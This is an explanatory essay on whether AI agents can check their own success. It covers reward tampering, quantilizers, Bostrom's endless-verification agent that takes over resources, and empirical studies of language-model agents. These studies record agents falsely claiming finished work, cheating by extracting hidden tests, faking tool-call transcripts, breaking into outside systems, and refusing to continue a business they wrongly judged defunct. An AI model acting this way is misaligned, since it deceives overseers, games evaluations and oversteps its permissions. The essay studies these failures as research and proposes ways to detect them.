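| Action | Grade when the agent carries out the graded action | Average grade when the two are drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| Run the machine | 1 | 3.5 |
| Interfere with the grading | 5 | 2.5 |

With separate draws, the interference inflates half of all grades by 5, whichever action the supervisor is grading. Both actions' average grades rise by 2.5, so running the machine still averages 1 more. The interference makes training noisier but no longer gives interfering an advantage.

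This works because the false 5 doesn't depend on which action is graded. If interference could raise only the grade for interfering, that action would average 2.5 against 1 for running the machine, and training would favour it. Uesato and colleagues therefore prove their result for a particular class of corruption. They also tested the method in simulated 3D environments where tampering was possible. The supervisor must also be able to judge a proposed action before seeing its result. An owner can easily disapprove of passing cards under a counter, but might find it harder to judge a new setting for the machine.

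*MONA* extends the approval idea to plans with several steps. It rewards each step only for how good it looks to a supervisor at the time, so the agent gains nothing from a step that merely prepares for a better reading later. The agent also can't discover good long plans that the supervisor doesn't recognise.

### Asking the agent's own model

A capable agent may correctly predict that a reading will be false. For example, if it plans to set the counter to 1,000 while the machine is jammed, its model still represents the machine as jammed. The Alignment Research Center's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) examines how to train a system to report what its model represents, even when people can't verify the answer from the readings. The system's answers would let the owner compare the counter with the agent's model of the machine.

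The report's main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People see the vault through a camera, and the system can predict what the camera will show. They add a component called a reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and train it on cases where they know the answer. The reporter could learn to translate the relevant part of the system's model into words, or it could learn to predict what a person would conclude from the camera picture. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers whenever the picture is reliable, and the cases people can label with confidence are the ones where it is.

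As before, several causes could produce the same label, so more labels of the same kind don't help. The Alignment Research Center considers ways of favouring the honest reporter, such as penalising a reporter that uses too much computation, and describes cases where each could fail. It is looking for a method that would work in the worst case, so a method it rejects might still work on the systems people actually build.

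Even an honest reporter would not replace the physical count. It would reveal a false reading if the agent's model represented the reading as false, but it would also repeat the model's mistakes. For example, an agent whose model rules out jams would sincerely report that a jammed machine was running.

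## Checking that never stops

In the earlier examples, the factory agent stopped inspecting its machine when another inspection would have lost more paperclips than it saved, because the machine could have been making paperclips during that time. If the agent's goal is instead to make exactly one million paperclips, the machine has nothing left to do once a million are in the store, so further checking takes nothing away from the goal.

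In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an agent that keeps checking because it can never be certain it has succeeded. It may have miscounted its paperclips, hallucinated them, or acquired a false memory of making them. Bostrom says that a sensible Bayesian agent "would never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed (quoted in a summary of the book by IEET, a technology think tank).

The agent's response to this doubt depends on the wording of the goal. If the goal is to make at least a million paperclips, the agent can make spares in case some are missing. If the goal is to make exactly a million, a spare would make a correct total wrong, so the agent recounts instead.

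Recounting with the same camera can't reveal a fault in the camera or in the agent's own reasoning. The agent therefore has a reason to seek better equipment to check for less likely errors, and Bostrom imagines it building a huge computer to think about obscure ways it might have failed. He calls this kind of outcome infrastructure profusion, in which an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment that serves its goal.

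The argument needs four premises:

- Acting costs the agent nothing.
- The agent has no other goal that needs the same resources.
- It has no deadline.
- Its probability of having failed never reaches zero.

### How many recounts

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the store is short without the agent knowing. Each recount finds nine-tenths of the shortfalls that earlier counts missed, and the agent repairs any it finds. The chance of an undetected shortfall therefore falls tenfold each time. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, recount number n adds

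0.9 × 0.01 × (1/10)^(n − 1)

to the agent's expected utility. The first recount adds 0.009, the fourth 0.000009 and the fifth 0.0000009. These gains never reach zero, so an agent with free recounts never stops. If each recount costs a millionth of the goal's value, the fourth is worth making and the fifth isn't.

| Cost of a recount, as a share of the goal's value | Recounts before the agent stops |
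|---|---|
| One hundredth | 0 |
| One thousandth | 1 |
| One millionth | 4 |
| One billionth | 7 |
| Nothing | It never stops |

If a designer sets the penalty for recounting a thousand times too low, the agent does only three extra recounts. On these figures, the problem looks easy to solve.

Rounding could also stop an agent on a real computer from recounting forever. If the agent stores its probability of success in the usual 64-bit format, the figure rounds to exactly 1 after 15 recounts, and a sixteenth appears to add nothing. The agent is then indifferent between stopping and recounting, so its program must break the tie in favour of stopping. This safeguard is fragile because an agent that stored its probability of failure instead could distinguish far smaller chances of failure.

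### Whether the agent has a cost

The table is based on the assumption that the agent cares about the cost. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that a cost is something you don't want, so a claim about a superintelligence's costs is a claim about its desires. Gallow uses this to challenge the assumption that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost, but it applies equally to the assumption that endless checking would be costly. An agent that scores only whether a million paperclips exist doesn't care how much electricity it uses, even though the factory's owner has to pay for it.

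The designer therefore has to write a penalty for checking into the utility function, and what the penalty covers matters more than its size. If every recount carries the same penalty, the agent has a reason to make each one enormous. Four ordinary recounts would subtract four millionths from its utility, while one recount that used every computer in the town would subtract one millionth and might be more thorough. A penalty for energy use avoids this if it includes energy used by any machine or assistant the agent sets to work. But if the penalty is based on the electricity meter's reading, the agent can reduce it by bypassing the meter. The penalty has to depend on the energy actually used, which raises the same difficulties as a goal about actual paperclips.

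A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 12* suggests capping the total energy that the agent and everything it controls may use. The agent would probably recount until it had used up its allowance, which is wasteful but finite. The commenter isn't sure this would add much safety.

Another goal can also give an agent a reason to stop checking, just as people usually stop recounting because they have something else to do. But the goal must be one that can always use more resources, such as making as many staples as possible. An agent that only has to make a million paperclips, paint the store and answer a letter can doubt that it has done any of them, and once all three seem complete it has nothing better to do than check. Adding the staples goal would end the recounting, but it would give the agent a new reason to take over the town.

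### Deadlines

Now suppose the goal is for exactly a million paperclips to exist at midnight tonight. After midnight, nothing the agent does can affect whether the goal was met, so another recount is worthless even if it takes no effort. If the agent finishes at six in the evening and each recount takes an hour, it can recount six times before midnight, which leaves a one in 100 million chance of an undetected shortfall. A more capable agent might fit in more checks by seizing other computers. The deadline limits how long it has to do this, and a short deadline makes building new infrastructure less attractive, but a deadline doesn't prohibit any action.

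Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible, with no fixed deadline. Improving its own mind or hoarding resources would only delay the milk, so either would be irrational.

This is true before the delivery. Afterwards, the agent can no longer delay the milk, but it can still doubt that the milk arrived. Suppose late milk loses half its value every hour, and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it failed. A check one hour later that would reveal any failure and let the agent fix it at once is worth 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005 of the goal's value. Ten hours later, a check is worth about 0.00001. The value keeps falling but never reaches zero, so if checking has no downside, the agent fetches the milk promptly and then checks forever.

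The objection shows that the milk goal would be unsafe to build, but Gallow doesn't propose building it. Gallow uses the example to show that some desires give an agent no reason to gather resources in some decisions. Gallow also proves that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each act over the other. So some goals favour stopping over another check, and the designer's difficulty is to find one that also gets the paperclips made.

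A repeating goal might limit the checking. If the agent must make exactly a million paperclips every year, drastic checking this year can endanger next year's production. Suppose eight recounts have reduced the chance of a shortfall to one in ten billion. The agent could seize the power station to check further, but there is a one in a million chance that people would resist and close the factory for the following year. Seizing the station is then at least 10,000 times as likely to cause a missed target as to prevent one, so the agent leaves it alone.

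That reasoning depends on people being able to resist. As the agent becomes more powerful, it faces less risk and so has less reason for restraint. A repeating goal also gives the agent a lasting reason to stockpile wire and to stop anyone from closing the factory, whereas an agent with a single deadline has no reason to do either after the deadline passes.

### Settling for good enough

The owner could instead tell the agent to stop once it is 95% sure of success. In the example, it is 99% sure before the first recount, so it would stop immediately.

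The agent doesn't then have to make sure that it really is 95% sure, and then make sure of that, because the program only has to compare a stored number with 0.95 and stop if the number is higher, without holding any belief about the comparison. According to IEET, Bostrom's own objection is that the agent might reach 95% by some method that no person would think of. The summary leaves open how seriously to take such remote possibilities.

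A more definite difficulty is where to put the threshold in the program. If the agent still maximises its probability of success, a separate line of code that switches it off at 95% is an obstacle to its goal, so an agent that can rewrite its code has a reason to delete that line. If the threshold is part of the goal, so that the agent scores 1 for being at least 95% sure of success, the goal is about the agent's own belief. The agent might then raise its confidence without improving the store.

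Satisficing avoids both of these by having the agent accept any plan whose expected utility is above a threshold, instead of looking for the best one. Stopping now is acceptable under this rule, but so are recounting a thousand times and covering a planet in computers, and the rule doesn't determine which the agent chooses.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) examines a satisficer that picks at random among the acceptable outcomes. In one example, outcomes A, B and C are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the threshold is 3. In two of the six possible orders, the satisficer is more likely to pick A or B than C, and in the other four the chances are equal. The paper proves a general tendency of this kind for both satisficers and agents that maximise. In the factory, there are many ways to carry on and only one way to stop. If 1,000 plans are good enough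 and one of them is to stop, a satisficer that picks at random stops with a probability of 0.001.

The theorem holds for most ways of assigning utilities, so it can't be used to predict with certainty what an agent with one particular goal will do. A designer could also require the satisficer to pick the least active acceptable plan. But if "least active" refers only to the agent's own movements, that plan might be to build a maximiser and leave the work to it.

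Risk aversion, which *Superintelligence 12* lists among the possible remedies, doesn't help with this goal. If the only outcomes are success and failure, an agent prefers whichever plan makes success more likely, however much it dislikes risk.

### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a more exact version of satisficing. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the probabilities that a person would take various actions. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer chooses from the top 10%.

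Suppose the base distribution describes what a careful storekeeper would do after the first count, and recounts are free:

| Plan | Storekeeper | 0.5-quantilizer | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 60% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Recount once | 30% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Recount twice | just under 10% | just under 20% | almost 100% | 0 |
| Take over the town's computers and recount | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100% |

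The takeover ranks highest on expected utility, so the maximiser always chooses it. The 0.1-quantilizer chooses it ten times as often as the storekeeper would, which is still very rarely. This is an instance of Taylor's general bound, under which a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of following the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. Nobody has to list the possible harms in advance, which is an advantage over penalising the agent for using energy.

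A quantilizer's protection comes entirely from its base distribution. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, which gives a takeover the same probability as any other option. It groups them with satisficers in its results on power-seeking.

MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the 0.1-quantilizer chooses again every hour from the same distribution, it will recount twice every hour and never stop. Over a year, its chance of a takeover grows to about 8%. A real storekeeper would lose patience, though. If the storekeeper's chance of starting another recount falls to 1% after ten recounts, the quantilizer's chance of doing so is at most 10%, and it will soon stop.

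The agent could instead choose a single complete plan for the year from the plans a storekeeper might follow, and the bound would then apply to the whole year. But the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states, as *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* points out, so a method that has to scan a large share of them soon becomes impractical. How to train a quantilizer at all is still an open problem, according to a comment in a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation.

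A quantilizer might also replace itself. MIRI notes that maximising is an effective way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilize, so a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if that would be bizarre under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* is less reassuring, noting that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. These claims are compatible because the base distribution can make delegation to a maximiser improbable even though the agent has no motive of its own to avoid it. A base distribution taken from engineers who often build maximisers would therefore give little protection.

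*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) removes the preference for higher scores. Its agents aim for a target score and choose at random between actions that would fall short of it and actions that would exceed it. In the factory, stopping gives a 0.99 chance of success and one recount gives 0.999. An agent with a target of 0.995 would recount with probability 5/9 and otherwise stop. It has no reason to want a bigger computer, since a higher chance of success would take it past its target.

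The target can also cover several events. The owner could ask for at least a 95% chance of a million paperclips and at most a 0.1% chance that the agent draws power from outside the factory. This would rule out plans to seize the power station, but someone has to anticipate that risk when setting the target.

### Whether the agent can trust its record of checks

To stop after four recounts, an agent must know that it has made four. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, study ideal agents whose memory is part of the environment, so the environment can alter it. This problem is in some ways the reverse of the delusion box, which they had written about the year before, because here the environment deceives the agent.

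The agent's one test is to work out what it would have done at each point in the recorded history. If the recorded action differs, the record is false. Suppose that, according to the log, the agent found 3,000 paperclips missing and went on to paint the store. It would never have done that, so somebody or something has changed the log.

A forgery that fits the agent's behaviour passes this test. In Orseau and Ring's proof, the environment lets the record grow for a number of steps, deletes the most recent half of those steps, changes the last remaining observation and repeats the process. The agent always sees a plausible history, but about half of its past is missing. A similar fault in the factory could erase the latest entry whenever the log showed three recounts, so the agent would never reach four, however low its stopping point.

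A reliable clock would reveal missing entries, since the log should contain one for every hour. But Orseau and Ring argue that the environment can deceive a reward-seeking agent any number of times. Once such an agent stops exploring, its behaviour is predictable, so the environment can write a complete false history that contains exactly the actions the agent would have taken. Encrypting the log doesn't help in general, because the encrypted log is also in the environment, which may prevent the agent from writing to it as intended. They argue that the environment can deceive a knowledge-seeking agent only a limited number of times, since nothing can consistently predict its actions, though they admit a gap in this argument.

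Doubts about memory can bring back endless checking even if every recount has a cost. Let f be the probability, at any moment, that the agent's record of recounts is false and it hasn't made any. The chance of a shortfall in that case is still 1%, so another recount is worth at least

f × 0.01 × 0.9

If another recount lowers utility by one millionth, it is worthwhile whenever f is above about 1 in 9,000. But a moment later that recount is one more entry in a record that the agent doubts as much as before, so the agent that stopped after four recounts will now never stop. False memories can also make an agent stop too early. If its log shows four recounts that never happened, it will stop at once, with a 1% chance of a shortfall.

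A similar doubt applies to deadlines. An agent that can't trust its memory doesn't know how many steps have passed. If it always gives some probability to its clock being wrong, it can never rule out that the deadline is still to come, so a recount with no penalty always keeps some tiny value. A deadline therefore stops over-verification only if each recount also carries a small penalty or the agent accepts its clock without question.

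Orseau and Ring also prove that an agent that chooses at random can do better than any deterministic one when the environment keeps resetting its memory. In their example, the environment gives the agent the same memory at every step until it acts differently from how it did at the second step. A deterministic agent with the same memory always takes the same action, so it never earns any reward, while an agent that chooses between two actions by coin toss earns half the maximum on average.

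The factory agent could also decide at random when to stop. If its memory returns to "no recounts yet" after every recount, a deterministic agent that starts one recount will keep recounting for ever. An agent that stops with a probability of one tenth each time it decides whether to recount will make nine recounts on average before stopping, without having to remember any of them. The owner could also limit the recounts by keeping the tally in a book that the agent can't alter and switching the machine off after the fourth entry.

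## What language-model agents report and what they have done

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a text, chooses an action such as running a command or sending an email, receives the result as more text, and repeats. The text includes the model's own earlier remarks, so the agent writes much of its own record of the world. If it wrote "the wire has arrived", that sentence stays in the record and the next step builds on it, whether the model had checked the wire rack or only guessed.

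When the text grows too long or a new session begins, the agent may have little more than its notes to rely on. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from real software work. An agent created four files for pending tasks and reported that the number of tasks had risen from 6 to 14, when it had risen to 10. The user noticed, and the agent had to correct the project's status file as well as its report. Even if only 5% of an agent's entries are false, independently of each other, a plan that relies on ten of them has about a 40% chance of including at least one false entry.

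False or misleading results can come from quite different failures, and the evidence for each is in a different place:

| What goes wrong | In the factory | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly believes that an action worked | It orders wire and logs it as delivered on the expected date | On the wire rack |
| The agent reports an action it never took | It says it opened 40 crates but opened 12 | In the list of its actions |
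| The agent works for the scorer instead of the task | It finds the inspector's expected total and copies it into the log | In how it got the result |

An owner who compared the agent's reports with the list of its actions would catch the unopened crates but not the missing wire, because the agent did order the wire.

### Stock that had not arrived

Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine in *Vending-Bench*. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders goods from suppliers by email and tells a second agent to move them from storage into the machine. Its score is its final net worth, which counts cash and unsold stock. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

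The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged $2,218, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. The model's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in this test, but their failures are still instructive. The supplier's confirmation email gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agents assumed the goods were already in storage, although the delivery could come later in the day. They told the second agent to stock the machine, and it replied that the goods weren't there.

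The agents received evidence of a mismatch but responded badly to it. In its shortest run, Sonnet concluded that the system had failed, announced that the business was closed, and told the FBI that the continuing $2 fee was a crime. It read its own announcements back as part of the record, and eventually refused to continue, saying that no business existed. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before a delivery, and then sent the supplier daily threats over goods that had since arrived. In either case, checking again the next day would have been enough to correct the mistake. A run of Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered when the model noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to stock the machine.

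Running out of memory doesn't explain these failures well. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.17 between the day the agent's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped. The agents' false beliefs were plain errors that gained them nothing, since an empty machine earns nothing and the score counted only real cash and stock. The score alone wouldn't have revealed the delivery mistake, which Backlund and Petersson found by reading what the agents wrote. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark of vending businesses, also notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

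### When the reply goes missing

An agent can also end up with a false belief through no fault in its reasoning. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) describes a request that takes effect on a server but whose reply gets lost, so the agent sees only a timeout. Suppose the factory agent's order for wire times out. Ordering again will buy twice as much wire as the factory needs if the first order went through, and waiting will leave the machine idle if it didn't. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases, so reasoning alone can't guarantee the right choice. The supplier could let the agent look up whether the order exists, or accept a key with each order and treat two orders with the same key as one.

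Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, combined the two remedies in a program that sits between the agent and its tools. After an unclear reply, the program looks up the actual state and repeats the action only if it didn't happen. If the state is still unclear, the program waits and looks again. They compared this with ordinary retries in 300 simulated runs, using one small Gemini model and injected faults. Duplicate actions fell significantly, while the rate of task success stayed about the same. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the checks, because the ordinary agent was instructed to retry without checking.

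Their design also handles two ways a check after an action can mislead. Some databases take a while to show a change, so an early lookup may suggest that a successful action failed. The lookup can therefore return "unknown" as well as yes or no. Checking only that an invoice exists would miss a wrong amount, so the lookup has to test every required field, and somebody must write that test for each kind of task.

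Wang tested several improvements to the tools separately, keeping the task, the model and the injected fault the same. Across three families of models, checking the final state reduced false claims about the outcome by 27.8 percentage points. The benefit varied widely between models, and Wang suggests that some of these mechanisms partly do what a good model would do itself. Since Wang chose faults that the mechanisms address, the figure doesn't measure how much they would help in ordinary use.

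Checks also use computation, which developers usually count in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Verify–Backtrack Loop* (2026) added checks on whether an agent was ready for its next step and a diagnosis after repeated failures. These additions increased the tokens used per attempt on every benchmark. Tokens per solved task fell on the harder tasks of AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks with everyday apps. They stayed about level on an easier benchmark and rose on a third, even though the agent solved many more tasks there.

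The results can differ like this because checks are most likely to reduce the tokens used per solved task when the agent often fails and the check can correct the failure. Suppose checks add 30% to the tokens for each attempt. If they raise the success rate from 40% to 60%, the tokens per solved task fall by about 13%. If they raise it from 90% to 95%, the tokens per solved task rise by about 23%.

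An agent can save tokens by checking only some actions. In *As Expected?* (2026), an agent states what it expects an action to change, compares this with what it then observes, and stops if the two differ. It skips the comparison for actions that only gather information. Like the PLANEX robot, it doesn't assume that an action had its intended effect just because it ran without an error.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for checking before the action instead. If an agent asks to insert text "after line 12" and the file has changed since the agent last read it, the text goes into the wrong place without an error message. A later test will miss the damage unless it covers that part of the file. A guard that refuses any edit it can't verify will sometimes block a valid one. The agent can retry a blocked edit, but it may never discover a silent mistake. The guard is designed to catch an agent's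 mistakes and not to stop an agent that tries to get round it.

### Claims to have finished

Smaller studies, including a 2025 investigation by the research organisation Transluce of an early version of OpenAI's o3, had already found language models claiming to have taken actions they hadn't. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) cite the Transluce investigation, among other evidence, and set out to measure how often newer agents make such false claims.

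Researchers asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service, and to say how they had scoped the review. Each collection was short enough for the model to read all at once. A program then searched the record of each run for lines that occur in only one file, and counted a file as covered if even one such line had reached the agent, a very lenient standard. Another language model compared the agent's report with the list of covered files.

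In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. The reports on those incomplete reviews divide as follows:

| What the agent reported | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|
| It had read everything | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 27.5% |
| That the review was incomplete | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the reports in the first two rows misleading. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and more capable models in the same family did no better.

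The false claims also concealed defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted that their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users knew that the files still needed checking.

Requiring the agents to share the work with helper agents increased coverage but did not make their reports more honest. When reviews remained incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap. Adding helpers can get more files read without giving any agent a reason to compare the final report with what the helpers did.

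These rates don't describe agents' work in general. The tasks covered only five kinds of review, and Smyth and colleagues made them long and scattered because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have affected that model's results.

Yang and colleagues studied a more natural sample of coding-agent sessions, which developers had agreed to share. They compared 435 agent reports with records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They separately sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% of these claims overstated what the work had achieved, while 4% misreported whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. Users probably notice a broken program more easily than an invented action, so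 the 4% figure may be too low.

In most of these cases, the agent had done real work but overstated what it achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another reported that its repair was running and healthy, but the health check was for the previous version. The list of actions would look convincing in both cases, so an owner would have to check whether the evidence was about the right object.

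When users challenged a false claim, they sent another 4.3 messages on average dealing with it. The agent's responses and commands took a recorded average of 12.7 minutes, with a median of 5.6. This excludes the time users spent reading and thinking, and none of these figures include claims that nobody challenged.

### Who can see the result

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false claims of success in customer-service tests, where agents change bookings, process returns and repair phone connections. Agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs. They claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures with airline and shop customers, but in only 3% with phone customers. Only in the phone tests can the simulated customer check the state independently, which is consistent with the idea that an independent check discourages false claims. But phone repair differs from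 booking flights in other ways, so Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis.

These percentages are shares of the failures, so they are of little use in judging how far to trust a claim of success. Agents falsely claimed success 616 times and actually succeeded 8,146 times. If every successful agent also claimed success, about 7% of all such claims were false. An owner who accepted them all would usually be right, which makes it tempting to stop checking.

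Asking another language model to judge the runs did little to help identify false successes. Advani measured how often a judge would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and none of the five judge models scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. The judges gave too much weight to confident closing messages. A simple program trained on word patterns scored 0.83. When each method could flag 10% of the runs for a person to inspect, the program found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. However, half of the program's alarms were false, and because it relies on wording, an agent could learn to avoid the words that trigger it.

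Yang and colleagues report better results in a newer study. They gave GPT-6 Astra each report, the record of the preceding work, and a list of common discrepancies to look for. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A judge therefore seems to do better when it compares individual claims with the relevant records than when it gives a verdict on the whole report. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, and Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors.

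### Scoring by the final state

Test designers can avoid relying on an agent's report by checking the state of the world after it has acted. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does this for customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a database of orders or bookings. Afterwards, a program compares the database with the one that a correct solution would have produced. An agent that tells the customer a refund is on its way gets no credit if the database contains no refund. Even the best agents of 2024 solved fewer than half of the tasks.

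Comparing the final database with the intended one is a weak test when the task requires no change. *τ-bench* includes some requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The correct final database is then identical to the original, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, showed that an agent which returned only empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o, although it had no knowledge of the rules and refused nothing.

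Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into a checklist. A test that compares states should accept every state that a correct solution could reach, check the parts that ought to stay unchanged, and have a target that a trivial change can't produce. For example, if the factory agent's task is to put 40 crates in the store, a test that only counts the crates will pass an agent that took them off a customer's lorry. Seven of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined had faults in their tests of whether an agent had succeeded.

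Comparing final states also leaves out how the agent reached them. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), it reduces the assessment to one yes-or-no question and leaves out efficiency and the quality of the conversation. Nor does it cover the agent's account of its work, so an agent loses no marks for falsely reporting that it has finished. Yang and colleagues therefore propose separate scores for the task and the report. The report score should also fall if the agent withdraws true claims, because otherwise the safest report would claim nothing.

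The final state of an environment can be used to reward agents in training as well as to score them in tests. *Agent World Model* (2026) compared three ways of deciding whether an agent had earned its reward. Agents were weakest when a language model judged them from the record of the run alone. They did better when a program checked the changes in the database, but the program sometimes rejected good work because of faults in the simulated environment. They did best when a language model judged them using the database changes. This judge added only about $1.80 to the cost of each training step of up to 1,024 runs.

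### Working for the scorer

None of this protects a test against an agent that reaches the right final state by stealing the answer. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half of the time. METR (2026) reports that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent program. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model submitted partial work containing code that would reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

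The result depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a failure may underrate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if it had tried, while counting it as a success measures the model's skill at defeating the test. The usual method also depends on METR noticing every cheat. METR adds that how often models cheat may depend on the wording of the tasks as well as on the model.

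Unlike mistaking a delivery date, extracting a hidden answer is purposeful. The model has to find the answer, get access to it and use it, and these steps make sense only as ways of getting a better score. Such extraction is the clearest evidence so far that language-model agents sometimes optimise their own outputs.

An agent may also tamper with the record that would expose it. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI agents, meant to run in isolation, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to beat a security test. METR investigated and found that some agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried out ways of altering them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A detector that compares the report with the transcript would miss a successful forgery, so the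 record of tool calls should come from a system that the agent can't write to.

Training can produce flattering outputs even without a plan to deceive. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate the replies of software tools. A language model judged the simulator's predictions during training, and the simulator began adding assurances of success to them. Its scores rose, but its predictions became no more accurate. An agent that planned with such a simulator would start with an internal model that overstated the agent's success.

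### Error or optimisation

The cause of a false claim to have read every file is harder to identify. Smyth and colleagues deliberately define overclaiming without reference to intention. The agent might have lost track of what it had read, or it might have learned that reports of complete work get better grades. The second explanation has some support, because OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful, a case of Goodhart's law. OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

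Smyth and colleagues offer two versions of this explanation but didn't test either. Perhaps graders couldn't tell finished work from a convincing report, so training rewarded the report. Or perhaps the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported. Training would then never have distinguished finishing from claiming to finish, just as Langosco and colleagues' agent never had to distinguish opening chests from collecting keys.

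If agents claim success falsely because real work takes more effort, false claims should be more common on harder tasks. Smyth and colleagues report that METR found cheating concentrated in its hardest tasks. But in Advani's AppWorld results, agents that failed and stated an outcome claimed success more often on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%). These were older models, and an agent that fails an easy task may not have understood it. Still, the pattern looks more like carelessness than a deliberate attempt to save effort. In the customer-service tests, the model with the highest rate of false claims reasons at length before it answers. In its reasoning, it often explained why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

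An agent's false claim could come from an honest mistake, a habit that training has rewarded, or a deliberate attempt to raise its score, and two experiments would help to tell these apart. Researchers could tell half of the agents that somebody will check their reports against an independent record of their tool calls. If false claims become rarer in that half, the agents are taking the scorer into account, because mistakes and fixed habits should continue much as before. Researchers could also give each agent a list of the files it hasn't opened just before it writes its report. An agent that had lost track would then open the files or admit the gap, whereas one with a habit of reporting complete work might still claim to have read them.
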